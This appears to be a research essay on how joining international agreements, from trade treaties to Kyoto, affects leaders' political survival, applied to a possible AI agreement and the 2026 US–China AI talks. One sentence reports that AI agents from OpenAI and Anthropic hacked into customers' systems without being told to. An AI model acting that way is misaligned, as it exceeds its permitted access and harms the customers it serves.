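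Another method uses an instrument, which is something that makes leaders more likely to join an agreement but has no other connection to their survival in office. For investment treaties, Arias and his colleagues used the number of conventions that a leader had signed through UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. The estimated benefit remained large for autocrats and was not significant for democrats. This instrument does little to rule out the possibility that leaders who last longer sign more treaties because they have more time, since they also have more time to sign UNESCO conventions. The model accounted for years in office, but leaders who expect to stay may be keener on both kinds of agreement.

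For international organisations, the instrument was the average number of memberships held by other countries in the region. Joining still appeared to help. But, as noted in the study, a peaceful region may have both more organisations and fewer coups. Memberships have also grown over the decades, and the main model makes a single adjustment for the post-Cold War period rather than one for each year. Other changes that made leaders safer over the same decades could therefore look like an effect of joining.

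Selection can also make a simple comparison understate how much an agreement helps leaders, if the least secure leaders are the most eager to join. *The Politics of Preferential Trade Liberalization in Authoritarian Countries* argues that new autocrats who came to power illegally are especially vulnerable to coups, and use trade agreements to win over exporters and put pressure on disloyal importers. Liu and Ornelas (2013), in *Free Trade Agreements and the Consolidation of Democracy*, argue that unstable democracies have an additional reason to join, because free trade reduces the profits that an authoritarian group could hand out after seizing power, which gives it less reason to seize power.

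The timing of the benefit is another reason to doubt that investment treaties help leaders stay in office. If the treaties help by giving companies legal protection, most of the benefit should come after ratification, when the treaty takes effect. But the estimates for treaties in force were generally less certain than those for signed treaties. Signing might help by attracting publicity or reassuring investors early, but the same pattern could appear if secure leaders simply sign more treaties.

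Together, the studies make it unlikely that ordinary agreements regularly cause leaders to lose office. If they did, selection effects would have to be hiding the harm in several quite different datasets. The studies are much weaker evidence that signing an agreement can add years to a leader's time in office.

### The harmful agreements that leaders avoid

Agreements can lower leaders' risk of losing office on average even if some of them raise it sharply. Suppose a leader with a 10% yearly risk of losing office considers joining ten organisations. Nine would each lower the risk by one percentage point, and the tenth would raise it by five. The average effect is a reduction of 0.4 points, about the same as the estimate for an ordinary membership. A leader who relied on that average would expect the tenth organisation to lower the risk slightly, when joining it would raise the risk to 15%.

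The *Foreign Policy Analysis* study predicts that leaders will avoid joining organisations that weaken their control or impose serious penalties. The agreements in the data are therefore mostly ones that leaders thought were politically safe. The same would be true of an AI agreement that a leader freely chose to sign after checking support at home, but less so of one accepted in a hurry after an accident or under pressure from a stronger country.

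There is little evidence on what happens to leaders who withdraw from agreements. The study suggests that withdrawing may hurt them politically, citing Yahya Jammeh, who took Gambia out of the Commonwealth in 2013, announced plans to leave the International Criminal Court in 2016 and lost an election that December. But Jammeh had ruled since a coup in 1994, and voters had many other reasons to want a change.

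Some commitments may make it harder for leaders to stay in office because they take away something leaders use to win support. Clark, Golder and Poast, in *Monetary Institutions and the Political Survival of Democratic Leaders*, argue that elected leaders are less likely to stay in office when they can use neither government spending nor interest rates to help the economy before an election. A limit on AI could have a similar effect if a government was relying on investment in data centres to support growth. The leader would lose some control over the economy but would still be blamed when it did badly.

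### Why a limit on AI may be different

Most agreements in these studies give someone at home a visible benefit. Exporters gain customers from a trade agreement, and an investment treaty may bring a factory that leaders can open and take credit for. A cap on training runs, by contrast, would mainly prevent things from happening, and its most visible result might be a cancelled data centre.

A trade agreement hurts some companies, but exporters have a reason to defend it. An agreement to limit AI might have fewer commercial defenders, especially if the leading developers all expected to lose from it. Smaller companies might support the limit if it stopped larger rivals from pulling ahead, but they would have to believe the rules would not later apply to them.

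The countries in the studies are another poor match. Arias and his colleagues wanted to study governments that needed foreign capital, so they left out members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Their results therefore exclude the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They include China, but changed little when it was left out. The human rights results cover only autocracies. The study of international organisations does include the leading AI countries, but most memberships conflict with national ambitions much less than a limit on frontier AI would.

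Some of the benefits of other international agreements could still carry over to AI agreements. Regular leaders' summits held under an AI agreement might bring the same publicity as other summits, which could suit a leader who wanted to look like a statesman. An agreement that gave members access to advanced chips would be more like an investment treaty.

A similar argument to the one about trade and recessions may apply to AI. After a serious AI accident, voters would want to know whether the government had been careless or too friendly with the companies. A leader who had signed an agreement could cite it as evidence that they had taken the danger seriously, but voters might conclude that the agreement had failed. The defence would probably work better if the accident involved a company or country outside the agreement.

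### Measuring the effect for AI

To measure the effect of AI agreements on tenure, researchers would need records of all leaders who had a chance to join, including those who refused and those whose legislatures blocked them. A list of signatories alone would have the same selection problem. The records should give separate dates for signing, ratification, entry into force and withdrawal, and show whether the leader was gaining or losing support before signing.

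The data would need to describe how each agreement burdened the country that joined it. A declaration of principles should not count the same as a cap that stops a company from training its next model. Useful measures would include cancelled projects, lost jobs, inspections and any compensation. Researchers would also have to record why each leader left office.

Even with good records, there may be too few leaders to detect an effect. Suppose joining an AI agreement raised the yearly risk of losing office from 10% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard test, researchers would need about 3,800 years of leadership among members and as many among non-members. Collecting that much data from an agreement with 50 members would take more than 75 years. If the risk rose to 15%, researchers would need nearly 700 years of leadership in each group, or about 14 years of data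 from 50 members. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that each year is independent and that members and non-members are otherwise alike.

The Council of Europe's AI convention will eventually provide some data, since countries are ratifying it at different times. But it does not cap training runs, so a leader who stayed in office after ratifying it would not have faced the losses that make such a cap politically risky. An agreement between only the United States and China would add two leader-years of data for each year it lasted, too few for a statistical study of tenure to reveal much about its effect.

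Opinion polls could give an earlier answer. If a government announced an agreement unexpectedly while a large survey was under way, researchers could compare people interviewed just before the announcement with those interviewed just after. They could then interview the same people again after the first inspections or cancelled projects. This would show whether the agreement changed support for the leader, and among whom. In a one-party state, researchers would instead have to look for promotions, dismissals and budget changes among the officials whose support the leader needs, much of which the government may keep secret.

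## Climate agreements, election timing and the fate of leaders who joined

Climate agreements resemble a limit on AI more than trade or investment treaties do, because governments that join them agree to restrain profitable industries at home for a benefit the whole world shares. The best-known example is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which developed countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It set no limits for China, India or other developing countries.

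### When governments ratify

A leader who expects an agreement to be unpopular can choose when to ratify it. In *When does cooperation win and why?*, Cazals and Sauquet (2013) tested whether elections affect that choice. They studied 48 global environmental agreements in 98 countries from 1976 to 1999, excluding periods when a country's elections were not free and fair. They expected leaders in rich countries to wait until after an election, when angry industries could do them less harm. Leaders in developing countries often face lighter obligations and may get aid or other favours in return, so they have a reason to ratify just before an election.

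Cazals and Sauquet used a Cox model, as some studies of leaders' tenure do, but modeled the time until ratification instead of the time until loss of office. In OECD countries, the ratification rate was 31% higher six to twelve months after an election than it was more than a year from any election. It did not rise in the first six months after an election, perhaps because governments need time to settle in. In developing countries, the rate was 36% higher in the six months before an election.

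These effects are smaller than they may sound. A 31% increase would raise a rich country's chance of ratifying from 10% in an ordinary six-month period to about 13% in the favoured one. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 66%. Over the whole year after an election, the increase in rich countries was 17%, which could easily have been due to chance.

When an election brought a different party to power in a rich country, the coefficients imply that the country ratified treaties at about half its usual rate for the first six months. New governments therefore did not rush to ratify treaties that their predecessors had neglected. But the pattern is not settled, because a later master's thesis, Werth's *Electoral Cycles and Environmental Cooperation*, found that re-elected leaders postpone ratification further into the new term.

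Many of the 48 agreements required little of the countries that joined, such as a convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents. Kyoto is on the list, but only three of the 98 countries had ratified it by the end of 1999. The published version, *How do elections affect international cooperation?* (2015), covers 41 agreements and also finds ratification cycles around elections. Neither version measures whether good timing helped leaders stay in office.

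### Treaties written with an election in mind

An approaching election may also change what a treaty contains. Spycher (2024), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, models two countries negotiating emissions cuts while a green party and a brown party compete for power in one of them. The green party cares more about climate damage than the median voter, and the brown party cares less. The government negotiates a treaty before the election, and the winner then decides whether to ratify it but cannot renegotiate it.

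A government can write a treaty that both parties would ratify, which Spycher calls a consensus treaty. Or it can write a differentiation treaty, which only one party would ratify, to give voters a clear choice. In one of Spycher's numerical examples, the green party gives climate damage 17% more weight than the median voter does, and the brown party gives it 17% less. The formulas imply these treaties for a green government:

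| Green government's situation | Cut in emissions | Who would ratify |
|---|---|---|
| No election ahead | 6.3% | Not at issue |
| Election ahead, office worth less | 4.6% | Both parties |
| Election ahead, office worth more | 5.1% | Green party only |

The green government gives up some of its ambition in both elections. In the second, this raises its chance of winning only from 55% to 55.07%.

A brown government has to compromise much less, because the green party will usually accept a weak treaty if the alternative is no treaty. Polarisation widens this difference. With the same settings, a brown successor would reject any treaty a green government could write once the parties' weights are more than about 20% away from the median voter's.

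Spycher did not test the model on real elections, but the model gives another reason, besides the ratification premium, why the side that wants restraint may have to settle for less. A president who wanted strict limits on AI might have to soften them so that a less worried successor would keep them. Softer limits could be good for the median voter, who might find the president's preferred limits too strict.

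### When voters learn too much from a pledge

Melnick (2024), in *Global Public Goods Provision, Information Dissemination, and Domestic Politics*, argues that publishing the targets governments set themselves under the Paris Agreement could discourage effort. A United Nations body publishes these targets, which is supposed to encourage effort. In the model, voters want a competent leader but cannot observe competence directly. They see only a rough sign of how hard the leader is working on a shared problem such as climate change, so leaders work harder than they otherwise would, to look competent before an election.

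One version gives each leader this payoff from policy:

u = A − (θ / 2) · a²

Here a is the leader's own effort, A is the total effort of all countries, and θ is how hard the leader finds the work. Without elections, a leader's best choice is an effort of 1/θ. Suppose θ is 1 for a competent leader and 2 for a less competent one, so they would choose 1 and 0.5. The wish to impress voters might raise these to 1.3 and 0.7 (invented figures). If an international body then publishes honest pledges that reveal how competent each leader is, extra effort no longer changes anyone's opinion, and effort falls back to 1 and 0.5.

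The result depends on leaders reporting honestly, and Melnick shows that less competent leaders will exaggerate if they value office highly enough. Voters in the model also don't care whether a leader keeps a promise, whereas people in the climate experiments did. The model gives reason to be wary of AI pledges that win leaders approval just for announcing them, but it probably overstates how much voters learn from an announcement.

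### The United States signs but does not ratify

In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the Kyoto Protocol, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any deal that limited developed countries' emissions unless developing countries also accepted scheduled limits in the same period (*S. Res. 98*, 1997; *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The resolution also opposed any deal that would seriously harm the American economy.

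The resolution did not bind President Bill Clinton, whose government agreed to the protocol that December and signed it in November 1998. In the White House's *Statement By The Press Secretary* (1998), his administration promised not to submit the treaty to the Senate until key developing countries participated meaningfully. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The Siege of Kyoto* (1998) criticised Senator Chuck Hagel for trying to bar the State Department from spending money to promote the protocol.

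Nearly three years after the Kyoto conference, a U.S. senator complained in *Senate Hearing 106-808* that the Foreign Relations Committee still had not received the treaty. According to the National Security Archive (2021), the Clinton administration realised it could not overcome the obstacles before leaving office.

By not submitting the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate, Clinton avoided a defeat like the one over the nuclear test ban, and he left office because of term limits. His vice president, Al Gore, took part in the Kyoto negotiations and lost the 2000 presidential election. Spycher suggests that Gore may have taken an ambitious position partly to help his campaign. The result was so close that many issues could have decided it, and nothing indicates that Kyoto in particular did. George W. Bush refused to ratify the protocol in 2001 and won re-election in 2004, so refusing evidently did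 not prevent his re-election.

### Australia punishes a refusal and a retreat

John Howard, Australia's conservative prime minister, also refused to ratify Kyoto, and lost the November 2007 election after eleven years in power. *Leadership Change, Policy Issues and Voter Defection in the 2010 Australian Election* (McAllister, Bean and Pietsch, 2012) reports that 67% of voters in a 2007 survey supported ratification and 8% opposed it.

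Howard had also weakened employment protections through the Work Choices laws. *The politics of industrial relations in Australia in 2007* credits the trade unions' campaign against those laws with greatly helping the opposition Labor Party. *Howard's End*, a study of the election, describes interest rates and climate change as also critical. Survey figures from McAllister and colleagues imply that about 16% of voters named industrial relations their most important issue in 2007, compared with 7% for global warming and 8% for the environment.

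Those figures don't show which issue changed votes. APO's *The 2007 federal election* reports that in two of the three surveys it compares, global warming was the main concern of people who had switched their vote since the previous election. Refusing Kyoto therefore probably hurt Howard, but he might well have lost anyway. During a severe drought, the protocol had also come to represent a wider complaint that he was doing too little about climate change.

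Kevin Rudd, the Labor leader who beat Howard, ratified Kyoto as one of his first acts. Australia was already roughly on course to meet its lenient target, so ratification required few immediate sacrifices. In mid-2008, 45% of voters thought Labor was the best party to handle climate change, and 18% chose the coalition Howard had led.

Rudd found it harder to carry out a climate policy. He proposed an emissions trading scheme, which would have made companies hold permits for their pollution, but the Australian Senate rejected it. On 27 April 2010 he announced that he would delay the scheme until 2012. Labor's support fell from 43% in the last poll before the announcement to 35% afterwards. Most of the voters who left went to the Greens. By May only 27% of those polled thought Labor was the best party on climate change.

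Labor's members of parliament replaced Rudd with his deputy, Julia Gillard, on 24 June. McAllister and colleagues call the delay a key reason for his removal, but they also say he controlled every detail of policy and seldom consulted senior ministers. He was also fighting mining companies, which spent A$22 million on advertisements against a proposed tax. That dispute helped weaken Rudd inside his party, although only 3% of voters named the tax as their most important issue in the 2010 election.

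Voters didn't remove Rudd directly, and 74% disapproved of how Labor had handled the change of leader. He lost his winning coalition in parliament because its members thought he would lose the next election. The fall in the polls makes it fairly likely that dropping the scheme contributed to his removal. The case also does not fit easily with Melnick's model, since voters had known about Rudd's climate commitments since 2007 and still reacted when he retreated. Ratifying Kyoto, by contrast, did him no visible harm.

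### Canada ratifies, does little and leaves

Canada's Liberal government ratified Kyoto in 2002. In *The Road not Taken*, Harrison (2007) notes that Canada and the United States had accepted comparable commitments and could both expect significant costs, and concludes that politicians' electoral incentives don't explain why only Canada ratified. Institutions may be part of the explanation. In *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, Harrison and Sundstrom (2007) found that leaders' own convictions can prevail where power is centralised, and a Canadian prime minister with a parliamentary majority doesn't need the two-thirds Senate vote that a US president needs to ratify a treaty. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien had also announced that he would retire, so he did not have to defend ratification at another election.

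Canada's Liberals did little to carry out the Kyoto Protocol, according to JURIST's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto protocol on climate change* (2011). Stephen Harper's Conservatives, who took office in 2006, said from the start that they would not implement it. But they lacked a majority in parliament, and domestic and foreign pressure obliged them to engage with the issue, according to *International Climate Change Policy in the Harper Era*.

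Harper won a majority in May 2011 and announced Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol that December, nearly four years before he had to face voters again. His environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that staying would require Canada to spend about $14 billion on emissions credits from abroad. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists (2011), Kent blamed the Liberals for accepting targets without a plan to meet them.

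Harper lost in 2015. The Angus Reid Institute's *Trudeau momentum spurs party to “sunny ways” majority* (2015) attributes the result to a "massive desire for change" after a long period of Conservative rule. The economy dominated the campaign, and few voters put the environment first. Withdrawal may have added to the case against Harper, but the evidence that it caused his defeat is very weak.

### Signing costs and implementation costs

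These histories support the idea that signing or ratifying an agreement usually does a leader little political harm. Clinton, Chrétien and Rudd all joined without obvious damage to themselves, and in each case the agreement imposed few burdens while they were preparing to leave office or in their first months in power.

It is harder to show that the costs of carrying out an agreement are what hurts leaders, because none of these leaders made industry bear the full cost of Kyoto. An early version of *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, which compared five countries and the European Union, found stronger opposition to ratification where the targets were more demanding. This finding supports the idea, but it concerns opposition, not loss of office. Also, leaders who expected serious trouble avoided imposing the costs, so their survival doesn't prove that imposing them would have been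 safe.

Gillard is a better test because her government introduced a carbon price in 2012. Labor replaced her as leader the following June and lost the September 2013 election to Tony Abbott, who had campaigned to abolish the policy. The result fits the idea, although years of fighting between Gillard and Rudd had also damaged the party.

Rudd lost support for failing to deliver a costly policy, before anyone had paid for it. His case suggests that a leader who joins an agreement with real obligations may anger industry by carrying it out or supporters by giving up. Both reactions are more likely once the agreement requires action at home.

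### What carries over to AI

Kyoto would have affected most households through energy prices. A cap on training runs would first affect a few developers, their investors and the suppliers of their chips and buildings. This might make voters less hostile, but the Australian mining dispute shows that a rich industry can damage a leader over a tax that hardly any voters consider their main concern. Equal limits can also burden countries unequally. Harrison told UBC, her university, that similar Kyoto targets required much more change from some countries than from others. An AI cap set just above the size of China's largest training runs might heavily restrict American companies without affecting Chinese ones.

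The costs of an AI agreement would probably arrive sooner than Kyoto's did. Kyoto's target period began more than ten years after the agreement was reached, so the leaders who accepted it could leave meeting the targets to their successors. AI changes so fast that a limit would have to take effect within a year or two to be of much use. A leader could still ratify early in a term, when the next election is furthest away, but companies would feel the effects before that election.

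Emissions cuts, like limits on AI, offer voters little visible benefit, since a country that makes them does not get noticeably better weather. Visible harm can still make people want action, as drought seems to have done in Australia, and a serious AI accident might have a similar effect. The number of countries involved is more encouraging for an AI agreement, because a few countries contain nearly all frontier AI development, whereas stopping climate change requires cuts in most large economies. If China accepted limits at the same time as the United States, an AI agreement would also avoid the main objection that American senators raised against Kyoto.

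## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

The US–China agreements on AI are much weaker commitments than the Kyoto Protocol, which was a treaty. Between September and November 2026, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks, to warn each other about AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. These agreements don't limit what either country can build. But they are the most direct evidence so far of how the leader of a major AI power handles domestic pressure over such a deal, and President Trump explained in public why he didn't want to go further.

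### The road to the Washington summit

The two governments had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume them. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials hoped for at least one round devoted to AI before Xi came to Washington in September. They wanted a working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. After several delays, AI became one item in trade talks between Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier.

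By then OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into customers' systems without being told to, and some of the loudest calls for rules came from the two companies. On 12 September Sam Altman said that Trump and Xi should both get the Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal on AI, which he thought would fit on one page. On 23 September he and Dario Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Amodei's plan, in which governments would start with promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

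Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues sent Trump their letter the same day. The Senate Commerce Committee release describes it as a call for a formal agreement. The senators wanted the talks to cover testing standards, monitoring of models, human control of autonomous systems and technical ways to check that both sides complied. They also argued that protecting American leadership in AI would require cooperation with other countries.

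On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. But Bessent had already proposed to He that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

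The White House published its account of the results on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. Both announced a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text left open what would count as an incident. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), doesn't define one either.

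The two texts use different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list kept "AI", and Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

### Trump's reasons for refusing more

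On 26 September, just after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Over the next few days he gave several reasons, which have different implications for what he might eventually sign.

Trump's main reason for not combining AI efforts with China was the American lead: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He suspected that people who wanted to slow AI down were trying to stop American progress, and he compared their warnings to climate change and the Russia investigation, both of which he has called hoaxes.

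The second reason was commercial. On 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He also said the race had one winner and one loser, according to 观察者网, which cited the South China Morning Post.

The third was secrecy. In the same report, Trump claimed that any joint action with China on AI could pass American secrets to Beijing. He had come close to saying this three days earlier: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

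The worry about secrets applies much more to some proposals than to others. Checking a rival's compliance, as the senators and Amodei wanted, could expose a lot. An incident channel exposes much less, although a warning that a model had escaped its controls would reveal something about the model. Trump's own government had just agreed to such a channel. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Testing methods are less sensitive than test results, but sharing them would still reveal something to a rival.

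According to RYT9, a Thai news site, Trump also said that he and Xi had not talked much about AI safety at the summit because he didn't want to do anything about it.

### An accord with companies instead

On 29 September, the day he warned about secrets, Trump had lunch at the White House with 17 technology leaders and then published a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI signed it. It lists four layers of controls and audits that the companies "should" adopt, including internal controls against unintended hacking by their systems and outside audits of whether those controls work. The companies are also to meet regularly to agree on best practices, but the accord does not specify how often.

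Trump described the accord as morally binding, which means that no court will enforce it. A June executive order, also voluntary, asked developers to let the government review their most advanced models up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access.

The accord was purely domestic, but it made it politically easier for Trump to refuse an international agreement. He could tell people who wanted guardrails that some now existed, without having to ask Congress for a vote or seek anything from China. Amodei's and Altman's companies also signed the accord, six days after the two men had asked the Security Council for an international arrangement.

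### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but without going into what it meant.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He listed this among the trip's main achievements. Later in the interview he put it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

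These are quite different promises. A drone that picked out and destroyed a single truck on its own would break the first version but probably not the second. The first would also be hard to reconcile with the autonomous weapons the United States is developing. Neither version defines "involved", so an officer who approved a list of a hundred targets in a minute would arguably qualify.

In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks together and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". According to the account, Trump also proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, which is surprising because he had said eight weeks earlier that he would rather not integrate. The account does not mention guardrails or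 a military pledge.

| Subject | American side | Chinese side | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "SI" dialogue, to meet by November | "AI" dialogue, to meet in November | In both governments' published texts |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | In both texts, with no definition of an incident |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed, according to BigGo Finance | Absent from Xinhua's account | Press report, with no text quoted |
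| Humans in military decisions | Bessent described an agreement | Absent from Xinhua's account | Spoken only |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent named it as a subject for the talks | Xi called for it | Each side's own statement, not a joint text |

Bessent may have described the military pledge accurately even though Xinhua didn't mention it, because leaders often agree on things in conversation that their officials never write down. But if China later denied making the pledge, the United States might have no text to cite.

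### Pressure from both directions

Democrats in Congress pressed Trump both to cooperate with China on safety and to be tougher on it over chips. While Cantwell's group was asking for an agreement, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set export policy by law rather than leave it to talks with Beijing or to Nvidia's chief executive. Ron Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store to China", mainly over trade, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

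A president could in principle satisfy both demands by agreeing on safety rules with China while denying it chips, but denying it chips makes an agreement harder to reach. Looser chip controls were among the main things Xi wanted from the Washington summit, so Trump would have been asking China to accept limits while offering it less in return.

One of the chip bills, though, might make a future agreement with China easier to verify. Tom Cotton, a Republican hawk, proposed requiring location tracking on advanced chips to keep them out of China, and making exporters report any that were diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to none. Inspectors would need much the same information to enforce a cap on computing power.

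Republicans mostly backed the president. Steve Daines praised Trump and Xi for working constructively, and in the same remarks warned that America had to keep leading the AI race. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium or heavy regulation would mean losing to China. Ted Cruz had joined bipartisan Senate talks on AI regulation, which stalled before the elections, and hoped to resume them afterwards.

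The industry was divided. Altman and Amodei wanted international rules, but trade groups representing most of the large AI companies and their suppliers lobbied against the chip bills. Roll Call quotes their complaint that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology was harmful. Foreign inspectors would presumably worry these groups much more.

### Did being a hawk make the talks cheaper?

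The ratification premium implies that a hawk should face less political risk than a dove when dealing with a rival. Trump's experience seems to fit. He gave Xi a state visit, set up a dialogue and announced a military pledge, and Daines, a Republican, responded with praise. Republicans might well have attacked a Democratic president who did the same.

This argument has two problems. Republicans had a partisan reason to support their own president, whatever they thought of his judgement on China. And the talks required so little of the United States that hawks had almost nothing to object to. Joe Biden, whom few would call a hawk, obtained the 2024 declaration on nuclear weapons, although he was about to leave office and had little to lose. Commitments this light may carry little political risk for any president.

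Trump's reputation was also weaker on chips than on most issues. Schumer attacked it by calling Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that its controls were the strictest in modern history, but it had loosened them in some cases.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The move resembled a side payment to hawks, like the extra defence spending Carter offered them while he was trying to get an arms treaty approved. But the new restrictions followed a scandal at Nvidia, which gave the administration a separate reason to act, so their timing is only weak evidence that they were meant to win over hawks.

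Xi met Trump as planned and kept talking about AI despite the new chip controls. That is mildly encouraging for a US president who might one day need to offer hawks tighter chip controls in return for their votes for an AI agreement. The evidence is weak, though, because Xi had not been asked to give anything up. China might respond very differently if it lost access to chips and had to accept a cap on training at the same time.

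### The uses of vagueness

In eight weeks, Trump went from wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" to agreeing on "minimum guardrails". He could do this without flatly contradicting himself because nobody had defined "guardrail". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had prepared a similar defence in September, when he wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That limit could reassure supporters who disliked the talks.

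Snyder and Borghard would expect a leader to avoid audience costs by arguing that the commitment didn't cover what happened. If an American drone killed someone without a human decision, Bessent could say the strike wasn't a major operation. If China failed to report an accident, Beijing could say it didn't count as an incident.

This case can't show how much the vagueness protected Trump, because a clear promise might have done him just as little political harm. He changed his tone two weeks after the midterms, too late for voters to react in that election, and the Constitution bars him from running again. Few people may have noticed the change anyway.

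Vagueness also does harm, though more to the agreement than to the leader. Beijing has little reason to rely on a promise that Trump could break without anyone being sure he had, and Washington has little reason to rely on an equally vague promise from Beijing. The senators asked for verification partly to fix this problem.

### What a Democratic Congress changes

Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms and take over in January 2027. They will then control its committees, which can hold hearings on what Trump and Xi agreed. Cantwell, Warren and Wyden are the senior Democrats on the Senate's commerce, banking and finance committees, so they would normally become the chairs. Democrats can't vote down the dialogue, the incident channel or the military pledge, because none of these needed congressional approval.

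They may have trouble getting a document to examine. The executive must report significant non-binding instruments to Congress, but it is unclear whether this requirement covers a pledge known only from a television interview.

A treaty would still need two-thirds of the Senate, and Democrats alone are far short of that, so the deciding vote would probably still be a Republican's. An agreement based on ordinary legislation looks more possible than before because Democrats could supply most of the votes, although most bills in the Senate need 60. In return, Democrats would very likely want the chip bills included in the deal. Those bills already have support in both parties and were pending in the annual defence bill when Xi visited.

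Democrats' incentives have become more mixed. Blocking an AI agreement would deny Trump a success, but 17 Democratic senators have publicly asked him to negotiate one. If they opposed the deal he brought back, they would have to explain why it was worse than no deal. Their natural objection would be that its verification was too weak, and that might well be a fair complaint.

### Fear of opponents, conviction or money

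Trump may not have refused because of domestic political risk. Fear of voters is an unlikely reason, because he refused five weeks before an election, in a month when most Americans told pollsters that slowing AI would be good. If he was worried about anyone at home, it was more likely a narrower group of supporters, such as hawks in his party or investors in AI.

The simplest alternative explanation is that Trump meant what he said. He gave the same main reason on 26 and 29 September. He had made American leadership in AI a priority for his government, and he thought the warnings of catastrophe were a hoax. Those views would be enough to turn him against a deal without domestic opposition. His change of language in November counts slightly against this explanation, but if the guardrails turn out to have no substance, he may not have changed his mind.

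Economic interest is another possible explanation, since Trump said that cooperation would hurt American companies, although the heads of two leading developers were asking for it. His chip policy is stronger evidence. He allowed Nvidia to sell H200 processors to China, which a president who cared only about staying ahead of China would have had little reason to do. However, H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders.

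Trump's refusals in late September could also have been a bargaining tactic. Roytburg noticed that Trump's public position didn't match Bessent's private diplomacy. Putnam's theory that a negotiator gets better terms by seeming hard to please might explain the mismatch. But the refusals came after the summit had produced its agreement, so any benefit would have had to come in a later round.

Internal records would be the best way to tell these explanations apart. Memoranda by Carter's aides show what they expected hawkish senators to demand. Similar papers from September 2026 might show whether Trump's advisers were discussing senators, company profits or estimates of China's progress, but historians will probably have to wait years to see them.

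A concrete offer would reveal a president's motives sooner. Suppose China proposed a verifiable freeze on the largest training runs, at a level that kept the United States ahead. A president who only wanted to preserve the lead should be interested. One who mainly wanted to protect company revenue would dislike it, because the companies couldn't sell better models. One who feared hawks would want Cotton or someone like him to endorse it first. A president who believed the race would have one winner would also refuse, because a freeze would keep the United States from winning, so a refusal alone wouldn't show whether he held that belief or was protecting revenue. Offering to compensate the companies for their losses might help distinguish the two. If Trump still refused, protecting revenue would be a poor explanation.

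Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the two governments put the military pledge in writing and define what it covers, Trump's critics will be able to hold him to it.

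## Political risks for leaders in China, Europe and smaller states

Xi Jinping took part in the same talks as Trump, but he faces no elections and needs no Senate vote. The people who could remove him are senior members of the Communist Party and the armed forces. European leaders depend on parliaments and coalition partners. In many smaller states, a leader who joins an AI agreement may have more to fear from displeasing the US government than from any company at home.

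### Who could punish China's leader?

Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that autocrats can also face audience costs, or punishment at home for backing down, which political scientists had long treated as mainly a democratic problem. In her account, these costs can arise when members of an autocrat's own elite are able and willing to act together, they see backing down as a failure, and foreigners can tell that punishment is possible.

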